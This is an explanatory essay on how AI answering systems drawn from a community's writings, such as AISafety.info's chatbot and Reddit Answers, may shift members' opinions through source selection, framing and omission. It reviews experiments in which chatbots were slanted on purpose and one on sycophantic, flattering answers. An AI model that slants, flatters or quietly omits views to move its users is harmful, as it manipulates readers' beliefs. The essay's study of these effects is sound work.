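# Can an AI question-answering system shift the opinions of the community it serves, and how?

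## What it means for an answering system to shift a community's opinions

A community answering system is an AI system that uses a community's own writings to answer questions, and whose users include members of that community. The community might be an online forum, a professional association or a research field, and its writings might be discussion threads, essays or a shared wiki. Members can now type a question and read a single composed answer, where before they searched the archive or posted the question and waited for replies.

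When many members of a community read answers from one system, a lean in those answers could reach all of them together. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) argues that most chatbot users rely on a handful of systems, and that an update to one of them could move many people's beliefs in the same direction. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Few studies directly examine one system in one community, and most of the evidence comes from related situations, such as paid survey participants discussing politics with a chatbot. How far that evidence applies to a community's own system depends partly on what the researchers measured.

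### How a community's writing gets into the answers

A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt (the question or instruction it receives). Nobody writes its answers in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training works. The model consists of layers of connected units, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to hold patterns in the text. Developers then refine the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer.

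If a developer includes a community's forum threads in the training text, those threads help set the weights along with everything else in it. A reader has no simple way to trace a sentence in an answer back to a thread. Newer posts have no effect until the developer trains again.

Text can also enter the system through a search run when someone asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a body of writing for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write a reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the method, joined a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index updated the information the system could use. A post written in the morning can therefore shape an answer that afternoon. Training and retrieval both affect the answer, because the model that writes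 up the retrieved passages still has whatever leanings it acquired in training.

### Beliefs and attitudes

"Opinion" here covers both beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true, and attitudes, which are how far a person favours or opposes something. On a cycling forum, "shops lose customers when a street closes to cars" expresses a belief, and "the city should close the High Street to cars" expresses an attitude. One can change without the other, as when a member learns that shops do not lose customers but still opposes the closure because of its effect on buses. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* that researchers use these words less strictly. Their model places a person somewhere between two extreme positions.

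Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Guingrich and colleagues review several accounts, including belief as a mental state whose content the world either matches or doesn't, as a disposition to act as if something were true, and as confidence high enough to act on. The last is the easiest to put in a questionnaire, since people can report their confidence as a number.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured belief change in 304 participants, who gave a rating on a slider, read an AI response and rated again. The slider ran from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true) for factual claims, and from 0% (complete disagreement) to 100% (complete agreement) for matters of opinion. Participants could not choose 50%, so everybody had to lean one way. The analysis separates a *switch*, where the person changes sides, from a *shift* in strength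 towards or away from the AI's position. Someone who goes from 45% to 55% has switched, while someone who goes from 60% to 90% has moved three times as far without switching, so a study that counted only switches would miss the larger change.

Moving a slider on a questionnaire does not show that a person has formed a settled belief. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for saying that a person has handed over the formation of a belief to an AI system: the person adopts the belief because of the system's output, then reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so over time. A questionnaire given immediately after the system's answer can provide evidence only of the first.

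### Three things that "shift" can mean

Suppose the cycling forum has ten members, and each privately rates the High Street closure from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely for). Before the answering system arrives, they post exactly what they think. The table shows their scores then and after three different changes.

| Situation | Scores of the ten members | Average | Range | Mean distance from the average |
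|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, thought and posted | 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 | 50 | 60 | 16 |
| The average moves | 30, 40, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 | 60 | 60 | 16 |
| The spread narrows | 35, 40, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 60, 65 | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| Only the posts change: what members think | 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 | 50 | 60 | 16 |
| Only the posts change: what members post | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 | 58 | 30 | 9.6 |

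When the average moves, all ten members become ten points more favourable and stay equally far apart. When the spread narrows, each member moves halfway to the middle, so they disagree much less, but the forum as a whole is no more for or against the closure. In the last change, the four opponents keep their views but post a neutral 50. Somebody who studied only the posts would wrongly conclude that the members' average opinion had risen by eight points and that the range of their opinions had halved.

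The table has two columns for spread because a change in opinions can alter one measure and not the other. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine things that researchers have meant by "polarization", including range, the highest score minus the lowest, and dispersion, which they illustrate with the average distance from the mean. Suppose the forum splits into two camps, with five members at 20 and five at 80. The mean is still 50 and the range still 60, so only the rise in the average distance from the mean, from 16 to 30, reveals the split.

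The gap between thought and speech has a long research history. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that some people will publicly side with a unanimous group against a plain fact. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of jurors in criminal trials would have voted privately against their jury's decision. Their model, which does not involve AI, gives each person a private and an expressed opinion and updates the two by separate rules:

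- new private opinion = λ × (weighted average of the person's own private opinion and the neighbours' expressed opinions) + (1 − λ) × the person's original opinion
- expressed opinion = φ × private opinion + (1 − φ) × average of the neighbours' expressed opinions

Here λ is the person's openness to influence and φ is their resilience to the pressure to conform, both between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a member starts at 20, their neighbours post 60 on average, and λ and φ are both one half. If the member's own view and the neighbours' posts count equally, they average to 40. The member's new private opinion is half of 40 plus half of the original 20, which is 30. The member then posts half of 30 plus half of 60, which is 45. Ye and colleagues prove that in a connected network, for almost all parameter values, opinions settle into lasting disagreement and everyone keeps a gap between their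 private and expressed opinions.

The first rule is the more worrying one for an answering system, because under it private opinions respond to what other people express. A system that at first changed only what members post could later change what they think. An answer that claims to report "what the forum believes" might also influence members much as their neighbours' average does in the model, though this is a conjecture that Ye and colleagues did not test.

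### How an experiment measures a shift

On a 0 to 100 opinion scale, 0 means complete disagreement and 100 means complete agreement. Researchers usually report the average change, which doesn't show whose opinions changed. An average rise of five points among ten members could mean that each member rose by five points, or that one rose by fifty and the other nine didn't change.

To find out whether an AI answer changed people's opinions, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the answer, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. The treatment effect is the treatment group's average opinion rating afterwards minus the control group's. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) define their effect this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across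 three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated political statements before and after the treatment, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The analysis also adjusts for each person's starting attitude, which makes the estimate more precise.

Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison counts every change in opinion as an effect of the answer. Suppose the average rating among readers of an answer rises from 50 to 57, while a control group's rises from 50 to 55. The answer's effect is two points, but the before-and-after comparison gives seven. The other five might come from the news, or from people reconsidering after being asked the question. People who give an extreme rating the first time also tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has happened to them.

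In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, participants rated a controversial topic, spent at least ten minutes on it and rated it again. Two groups debated a chatbot that took the opposite side, while a control group read a written statement of the opposite side and could search the web. On a five-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points with a standard chatbot and 0.93 with one that had personal information about the participant. The control group's ratings changed by 0.75, and neither chatbot group's change was significantly different from that. The chatbot groups' figures alone would therefore suggest more influence than the comparison supports.

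The study's design and size limit what one can conclude from it. It counted the size of each change in opinion but not the direction, so if one person moved up a point and another moved down a point, the average change would be one point even though their average opinion stayed the same. The control group also had something to read, so the study compares a chatbot with a text and a search engine, and provides little evidence about how a chatbot compares with nothing. The study was also small. The paper reports 259 participants after exclusions, although its three group sizes add up to 249. With groups of that size, a difference of less than about a third of a scale point would probably not have been statistically significant.

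Even a well-measured treatment effect applies only to people who got the answer, so it has to be adjusted before it describes a community. If four of the ten cyclists read an answer with an effect of five points, and the others hear nothing of it, the forum's average moves by two points. The effect is also an average, so an answer that moves half its readers up ten points and the other half down ten has a treatment effect of zero, even if it changes the spread of their opinions. The effect can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month, less than half of the immediate effect was left.

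Members of a community also talk to each other, unlike strangers in a survey. Suppose half of a forum reads the system's answers and shifts six points on an opinion scale, while the other half reads the first half's posts and shifts two. Comparing the two halves gives an effect of four points, which understates the readers' shift because the system indirectly influenced the control group too. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning whole forums, but then they need many forums. They also need private questionnaires as well as posts to tell whether members changed their opinions or only what they say publicly.

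### The channels

A channel is a route by which a system's answers can change opinions in a community. Seven of them matter here.

- Selection of sources: an answer draws on some members' writings and leaves out others, so readers meet one part of the community's thinking more often than the rest.
- Framing: two answers built from the same posts can put the weight on different things, such as the safety of cyclists or the takings of shops.
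- Argument: an answer gives reasons and evidence, and readers find them convincing.
- Editing of members' posts: a writing assistant suggests wording, and the member publishes something that leans further one way than the unaided draft would have.
- Public replies: the system answers one person in a thread where many others read the reply.
- Fewer exchanges between members: people who put their questions to the system put fewer to each other, and meet less disagreement and correction.
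- Return of output into the corpus: members post or repeat the system's answers, and the system later learns from those posts or retrieves them, which closes a feedback loop.

The channels may produce different kinds of shift. Editing first changes what members post, and may leave their private views unchanged. A persuasive argument for one side should mainly move the average opinion. Selection could move the average if it favours one camp, or narrow the spread of opinions if it keeps dropping the minority's posts. An experiment on one channel, with one outcome measure, therefore provides little evidence about the others.

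### Improvement or distortion

Some shifts are improvements. If the cyclists believe that shops lose customers when streets close, and an answer leads them to an accurate survey that found otherwise, their beliefs should change, and a large change is better than a small one. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories, but also one in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

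For beliefs, a researcher can check whether ratings moved towards the truth. Attitudes can't be checked this way, so the better test is how the change came about: whether the answer's claims were accurate, whether it left out what the other side had written, and whether members would stand by their new view if they knew about any errors or omissions. For example, two forums could each move four points in favour of closing the High Street, one after reading the shop survey and the other because the answer never mentioned the buses. The cause also matters when opinions converge, since members may have settled a factual question or dissenters may have stopped appearing in the answers.

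## Chatbots built on a community's own writings: AISafety.info and Reddit Answers

AISafety.info, a website run by volunteers, has a chatbot that answers questions about AI safety using the writings of people who work on it. Reddit Answers summarises users' threads from Reddit, a site made up of hundreds of thousands of discussion communities. Both tools use retrieval-augmented generation, so they base each answer on the few pieces of writing that a search returns. A view that many members hold can be lost at several points between the posts and the answer, and a rarer view can appear to be the general opinion.

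### A chatbot for AI safety

The AISafety.info chatbot belongs to Stampy, a project for educating people about the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The chatbot began when a member of LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI safety, offered a $5,000 bounty for a conversational agent. *Alignment Chatbot* (2023), a slide deck about the project, gives the sponsor's purpose as "Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, and "bingo" refers to the mistaken ideas about it that regulars have heard many times. Three students at McGill University built a prototype, which the Stampy volunteers developed further.

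So the sponsor wanted the system to change people's minds, or at least newcomers' minds. Many of the ideas on the card may simply be wrong, but the regulars decide what goes on it, and a newcomer can't easily tell whether they are being corrected or given one side of an unresolved dispute.

The chatbot takes its answers from the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of 14,271 documents that grew out of a 2022 survey of the field by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues. It holds research papers, newsletters, material from YouTube channels, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and the entire contents of seventeen blogs and websites. It also includes AISafety.info's own question-and-answer pages, which volunteers write by hand.

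It is unclear how up to date the chatbot's texts are. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the volunteers announced plans to give a chatbot a more prominent place on the website. But in August 2024 the newest files in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the public copy of the collection, were nine months old. The chatbot searches a separate database, which may have received later texts. If not, a member who asks what the field thinks gets its views as of late 2023, including any that their authors have since abandoned.

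### Reddit Answers and its 15 million users

Reddit Answers opened on 9 December 2024 to a limited number of users in the United States. Android Authority's *Reddit Answers is Reddit's answer to Google AI Overviews* (2024) described it as an AI-written summary of relevant material on the site, with links to posts and communities. By the end of 2025 Reddit had added five languages and largely merged the tool with its ordinary search, so people searching for a thread will often also see an AI-written answer.

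Reddit Answers had 15 million weekly users in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 1 million in the first quarter. Quartz's *Reddit benefits from strong user growth* instead reports a rise from 1 million to 15 million weekly queries in a year. The confusion goes back to Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, who called these figures "queries" on an earnings call in February 2026. Reddit (2026) corrected him in a footnote to the official transcript, which says the figures count weekly active uniques, the company's measure of individual users. The footnote doesn't give the number of questions those users asked.

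Those 15 million were about 3% of the 471 million people who used Reddit each week. If every one of them read an answer that moved them five points on a 100-point scale, and nobody else heard about it, the average opinion across the site would move by 0.16 points. The share could be far higher in a particular community, especially one that people consult for advice. Some of the 15 million may also have only glanced at a summary above their search results.

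Reddit has continued to grow, and IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026) put its weekly users at 515.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. It is harder to tell whether Answers has grown too. In February, Huffman expected the tool to handle more and more searches. On the July call, he told investors that "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit" (transcript published by Reddit, 2026), and the prepared remarks included no new figure for Answers.

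### Which writings get in

The AISafety.info chatbot searches a forum post only if it has a minimum karma, the score a post earns from readers' votes. The builders of the prototype had already removed LessWrong posts with negative karma so that the chatbot would not repeat foolish claims. This is a reasonable precaution, since anyone can post on a forum. But votes also express agreement, so a careful post that most readers dislike may score below a careless one that they like.

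Suppose the cycling forum's archive holds 100 passages about closing the High Street to cars, 70 in favour and 30 against. If a karma threshold admits 63 of the 70 but only 7 of the 30, the opponents' share falls from 30% of these passages to 10% of those the system can search. This is a severe case, because a passage against the closure is only about a quarter as likely to clear the threshold as one in favour. If a milder threshold admitted the same 63 passages in favour and half of those against, the opponents' share would be 19%.

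A comment's score depends partly on who happens to vote first. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly gave some new comments on a news-sharing website a single upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments than untouched ones, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Random downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers offset them. A system that selects by score therefore reflects some chance early votes as well as the community's judgement.

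Frequent writers are also overrepresented, because a search index holds passages rather than people. Suppose three of the forum's ten members oppose the closure. If one supporter has written 60 passages and everyone else has written five each, the opponents make up 30% of the members but wrote only 15 of the 105 passages, or 14%. The AI safety collection has this kind of imbalance built in, because it includes everything from the personal blogs of a few well-known writers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen, while posts by members who write only on LessWrong must be selected one by one.

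The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* warns developers who want to train a language model on it that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). A chatbot that searches the same posts has the same problem, since even accurate summaries of them could give a newcomer the wrong idea of what AI safety researchers in general believe.

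Reddit has far more to draw on, with 24 billion posts and comments by the company's count. Some of them differ from what members would have written without AI. Huffman told analysts that somebody might now write a comment with ChatGPT, and that he wanted automated posts clearly labeled.

### Cutting and searching

A search program works better on short passages than on long essays, so the developers split each document into passages. In the AI safety prototype, these were about 220 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, or roughly 160 English words. Many essays on disputed questions set out an opponent's argument in one paragraph and reply to it in the next. If the two land in separate passages, the search may return the argument without the reply, and the chatbot may then attribute the opponent's view to the author.

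The prototype attached the author's name and the document's title to every passage, so a user could ask what a particular researcher thought about a subject and get that researcher's own paragraphs, even if the name did not appear in them. This makes it easier to trace an opinion to a person, but mainly when the user already knows the person's name.

To search by meaning, the system uses an embedding model, a program that turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The model does the same to the user's question, and the system picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Closeness depends on subject matter and wording, not on how many community members agree with a passage. A question such as "Why is AI dangerous?" will probably be closer to passages that explain the danger than to passages that deny it, so part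 of an answer's slant may come from the user's question.

The language model receives only a few passages, so it may see none that express a minority view. Suppose the system drew five passages at random from a large archive. If 30% of the archive's passages express the view, each draw has a 0.7 chance of missing it, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If votes have cut the view's share to 10%, that chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Drawing more passages lowers the chance of missing the view, but the proportional drop is smaller when the view's share is smaller.

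| Share of passages holding the minority view | Absent from 5 passages | Absent from 10 | Absent from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 19% (the milder threshold) | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 10% (the severe threshold) | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A small sample can also make the minority view look like the majority view. With a 30% share, the minority view will supply three or more of the five passages 16% of the time, and a system that treated the majority of its passages as the majority of the forum would then report the wrong side as the majority.

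A real search ranks passages by how close they are to the question, so everybody who types the same question gets nearly the same five passages, as long as the index stays the same. In one respect this is worse than drawing passages at random. With random draws, a member who misses the minority view today might see it tomorrow, and different members would miss different things, whereas a ranked search tends to show the view to everyone who asks that question or to no one. The five closest passages could also all come from one long essay or from several posts by one author, in which case the answer rests on a single person's opinion.

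Developers can correct for this by requiring that the five passages come from five authors, or by searching separately for objections to whatever the first search returned. Either change would require them to judge which disagreements deserve space. A forum on vaccines, for example, would not want half of each answer to come from the few members who think vaccines contain microchips.

### Writing the answer and citing the sources

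The system now puts the passages into a prompt, along with the user's question and instructions about how to answer. The AISafety.info chatbot's instructions cover how to format citations and structure the answer. They also vary with which of three difficulty levels the user picks, so the same passages can produce a simple answer or a technical one. A simple answer may well lose qualifications and minority positions first, because they take up room, but nobody appears to have tested this on the chatbot.

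Suppose four of the five passages favour the street closure and one opposes it. The model could write that members support the closure, that most support it but some worry about the buses, or that members disagree. Each summary has some basis in the passages, but each gives readers a different impression of the forum. An answer posted by a user of the AI safety prototype shows how this can happen. Asked why people think AI is an existential risk, the prototype attributed the belief to "people" and briefly mentioned that others consider the problem too vague or unlikely. It then ended by stating, without attribution, that technical safety research was necessary to avoid catastrophe, which is the dominant view in its sources.

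In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023), Yusen Zhang and colleagues tested how fairly nine language models summarised divided opinion in six collections of social media posts, reviews and transcripts. They counted a summary as fair if it did not under-represent any group's perspective. They found low fairness in both the models' summaries and the reference summaries that people had written, so a human moderator who summed up a thread might not have done better.

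Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, gave models ten news articles about the same event and asked them to summarise the information on which the articles differed. GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, covered less than 40% of that information on average. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to what Reddit Answers or the AISafety.info chatbot would leave out today. News reports also differ from forum posts, where disagreement is often open and easy to spot. But even a better model cannot summarise a passage that the search failed to return.

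What a product leaves out also matters. TechRadar's *Reddit to add new AI tool* described Reddit Answers as filtering out irrelevancy and "personal digression". This saves time for somebody who wants a restaurant in Tokyo, the article's example. But on a question such as whether to take a medicine or leave a job, the only dissent in the thread may be one member's long account of how it went wrong, which could easily look like a digression.

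Both systems link to their sources, and the AISafety.info chatbot places each citation beside the claim it supports. A reader can follow the link to check whether the author holds the view. But the answer doesn't link to posts that the search did not return, so the reader would have to browse the forum to find them. Huffman seems to want the outside AI services that use Reddit's posts to encourage such visits. He told analysts that a person who asks one of these services for the best speaker should learn about r/audiophile, where they can discuss speakers with enthusiasts.

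The AISafety.info chatbot also shows readers text written by people. It recommends follow-up questions that volunteers have answered, set apart by a darker background, and gives one-sentence definitions of technical terms when the reader hovers over them. This hand-written material should be more reliable than the generated text, but a small team writes it, and every reader sees the same definition of a disputed term. Any bias in it would come from the editors rather than the model.

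### Being told what most members think

An answer that draws on a community's posts gives reasons for or against something and also suggests how many members agree. This impression of agreement can influence people even when the reasons are weak.

In Asch's conformity experiments, participants comparing the lengths of lines went along with the group's wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, they made only about a quarter as many errors. This is a reason to care whether a chatbot's answer mentions the minority view at all, even briefly. The comparison is limited, because Asch's participants spoke aloud in front of the group, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answer is usually alone, with nobody to embarrass them.

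In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied a situation closer to this private one. They asked 144 students to estimate the answers to factual questions five times and paid them for accuracy. Only some students learned between rounds what the others had estimated. The spread of those students' estimates narrowed, but their average got no more accurate. The students had no strong feelings about the questions, however, and people may hold more firmly to opinions about their own field.

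A short statement of consensus, which is closest to what a chatbot might write, seems to have a smaller effect on people's own beliefs. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, told American adults that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Participants' estimates of the scientists' agreement rose by about 13 points out of 100, but their own beliefs about climate change moved much less. Other researchers have disputed whether the change in beliefs was large enough to matter. The message was also true and about experts, and readers might give less credit to a claim about what Reddit users think.

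These experiments allow a rough estimate of the harm done when an answer omits a minority. Suppose an answer about the ten cyclists, whose scores average 50, leaves out the three firmest opponents, at 20, 30 and 30. The other seven average 60, so the answer makes the forum's opinion look ten points more favourable than it is. In the model by Ye and colleagues, if members are half open to influence and count the reported average as much as their own view, each ends up 2.5 points more favourable than after an accurate report. This assumes that a chatbot's summary influences members in the same way as their neighbours' opinions, which nobody has established. A member who has read the forum for years may disbelieve the summary, but a newcomer, for whom the AISafety.info chatbot was first intended, has no other impression to compare it with.

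### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured whether the AISafety.info chatbot or Reddit Answers changes its users' opinions. The evidence for each system concerns its sources, its design or its number of users, and the experiments on summaries and majorities used other people and other texts. It is therefore unclear whether the losses described above are common in these two systems or matter to their readers.

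Reddit could test whether Answers changes its users' opinions with tools it already has. Huffman told an analyst on the February call that users see different versions of the search bar, one much larger than the others, because the company is testing them. If Reddit assigns the versions at random, people with the large bar probably read more AI answers than otherwise similar people without it. Reddit could send both groups a short private questionnaire about a question their community disputes, and compare their responses to estimate the large bar's effect on opinion. It would need many participants, because some people with the large bar would ignore it and some without it would use Answers anyway, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

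The AISafety.info chatbot has fewer users to study, but it is easier to experiment on because its developers control the collection and the prompt. They planned to let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down and to use the ratings to compare prompts. The ratings would show which answers people like. To learn which answers change people's views, the developers could randomly give half the users an answer built from five passages by five authors who disagree, and ask all users for their opinion before and after reading their answer.

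## AI search summaries and factual answers that nobody meant to be persuasive

People usually ask a community's system questions to get information, and its developers usually want to provide it, but the answers might still change readers' opinions. The closest evidence comes from experiments with AI summaries on search pages, chatbot accounts of historical events, and chatbots that people use to look up a policy. In most of these experiments, the answers changed opinions, typically by less than ten points on a 100-point scale. In a set of British trials, however, chatbots affected people's knowledge and political views about as much as ordinary web search did.

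Some of the researchers slanted the answers on purpose to see the effect. Their participants didn't know this and read what looked like ordinary information.

### A summary on a page of search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run in April 2025 with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock search page about one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic saw the same twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only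 the benefits or only the harms.

The summary contained only what was already in the headlines and short descriptions on the page, so the control group had the same information. They also spent about as long looking at it. Any difference in opinion came from what the summary picked out and repeated.

Participants then rated the topic on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Compared with the control group, readers of a benefit summary were 0.38 points more favourable and readers of a harm summary 0.40 points less favourable. Because the scales run from 1 to 6, each shift equals about 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Readers of the two summaries ended up about 15 points apart on that scale, although both summaries covered the same twelve results.

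The harm summaries also made people less willing to do things like drink raw milk and changed their views on regulation, each by about a third of a point. The benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant either, so these results don't show that warnings persuade people more than promises do.

A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, although the difference was clear only for the harm summaries. A community answering system normally puts its answer first or shows nothing else, so the larger effect is probably the better estimate for such a system.

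In other respects the experiment was less like real use. Participants could not click on the results, the web addresses were invented, and half finished the study in less than five minutes. Xu and colleagues measured opinions only once, immediately after participants saw the page. Even a summary that is faithful to its sources can repeat their mistakes, and some of the material in the study was false. The researchers corrected it afterwards for the people who had seen it.

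Few developers would tell a community's system to report only one side, but a system that writes from five retrieved passages can do so by accident when none of them comes from the minority. The 8-point shift is a rough estimate of how far such an answer could move the opinion of a reader who doesn't know the subject well. An answer that gave the minority one sentence out of five would presumably move it less.

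### Latent bias in neutral answers

Latent bias is a slant in a system's output that nobody asked for, and it comes from the system's training, sources or instructions. Researchers can measure its effect only by testing the answers a model gives to plain requests. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,912 people who resembled the US population, in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest description of the experiment outside the paper, in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*.

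Participants read short summaries of two events that few Americans know much about: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests demanding more academic representation for ethnic minorities. One group read Wikipedia's version, and another read what GPT-4o wrote in reply to a neutral request. Two more groups read versions the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write with a liberal or a conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing, tone and emphasis.

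The participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and the readers of the neutral GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57. The difference equals 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of the shift that a deliberately one-sided search summary produced.

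Every group read a text, so we can't tell from the experiment which text was neutral. GPT-4o's version left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, which could mean that GPT-4o leans left, that Wikipedia's articles on these events lean right, or both. If a community's members used to read the wiki and now read the system's answers, a difference between the two will shift their opinions regardless of which, if either, is neutral.

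Karell told Dolan he had half expected to find nothing, since reading one short summary is a small thing. He thought the summaries had an effect because the events were obscure, and that a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably have had none. Two events are too few to show that GPT-4o leans the same way on history in general, let alone on cycling or AI safety.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains what may be another case of latent bias. Its control chatbot, meant to be neutral, was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that refused to take a stance on 76% of the statements in a political questionnaire. Yet both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable to multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking, after discussing them with this chatbot. Liberals tend to support both policies. A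 chatbot with a liberal slant did not shift participants' views any further.

It is hard to say whether the neutral chatbot distorted anyone's view. Many participants had never heard of the Lacey Act, and a person who learns that it restricts the trade in poached animals may reasonably approve of it. To separate the effect of any slant in the chatbot's answers from the effect of learning what the law does, the researchers would have needed a group that learned the same facts from another source.

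Small effects could add up in people who ask often. Karell made this point in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the experiment, but neither he nor his colleagues tested it. The total would depend on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a member reads one answer a month about the same question, each answer moves them 2.5 points, and half of their total shift fades before the next one. Their total shift is 3.75 points after the second answer and 4.4 after the third, and it never exceeds 5. If nothing faded, twelve answers would shift them 30 points. The lower total is more plausible, because people forget and because readers probably learn less from an argument they have already seen.

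### What a slanted chatbot emphasises

The main experiment by Fisher and colleagues shows how a chatbot's answers can become slanted. The researchers randomly gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be slanted. They had instructed the slanted versions on each topic, so the study is halfway between ordinary question answering and experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade. In the first of two tasks, a discussion of little-known policies, participants mostly treated the chatbot as a source of information. They asked what the topic was in about 81% of their opening messages, and only about 6% of people wanted the chatbot's opinion.

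Each participant discussed one policy that liberals tend to support and one that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the liberal chatbot lowered support for the conservative policies among members of both parties. The conservative chatbot raised support for these policies among Democrats but had no significant effect on Republicans, perhaps because they already supported them strongly. The conservative chatbot also lowered support for the liberal policies in both parties.

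The participants also played a mayor and divided a city budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed it and revised it. This task was further from ordinary question answering, since 48% asked for the chatbot's opinion and only 20% asked for facts. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from the changes made by members of the same party who used the neutral chatbot.

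To find out what the slanted chatbots had done differently, the researchers had GPT-4 label each budget conversation and checked a sample of its labels by hand. All three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, and the remaining difference fell just short of statistical significance. But their topics differed. The conservative chatbot brought up security and safety far more than the neutral one did, while the liberal chatbot talked more about fairness and the economy.

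This is framing, and a reader who checked every claim in such an answer might find nothing wrong. Slightly more than half of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and their opinions moved about as much as everyone else's. This evidence is weak, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed, but it suggests that a warning label on a community's system might achieve little unless it listed what the answer had left out.

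The experiment measured opinions immediately afterwards, and people exchanged only about five messages with the chatbot on average. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. A current model would write better answers, which might make a slant more persuasive, but it might also cover the other side more fully unless told not to.

### Answers that bend towards the asker

The systems discussed so far each favoured certain views, but a system can also favour the views of whoever is asking. This can happen through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to.

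*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a pre-registered experiment, tested the effects of flattery and slanted information separately. Participants read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list the candidates in order of preference. The AI gave each of four groups information that either favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected people's attitudes, and the flattering tone had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting.

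The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and one of its results conflicts with earlier work. It found that people who trusted AI more were less susceptible to the slanted information, whereas Xu and colleagues found that several effects of their summaries were stronger among such people. So there is no good basis yet for predicting whether a community of AI enthusiasts would be easier or harder to sway than one of sceptics.

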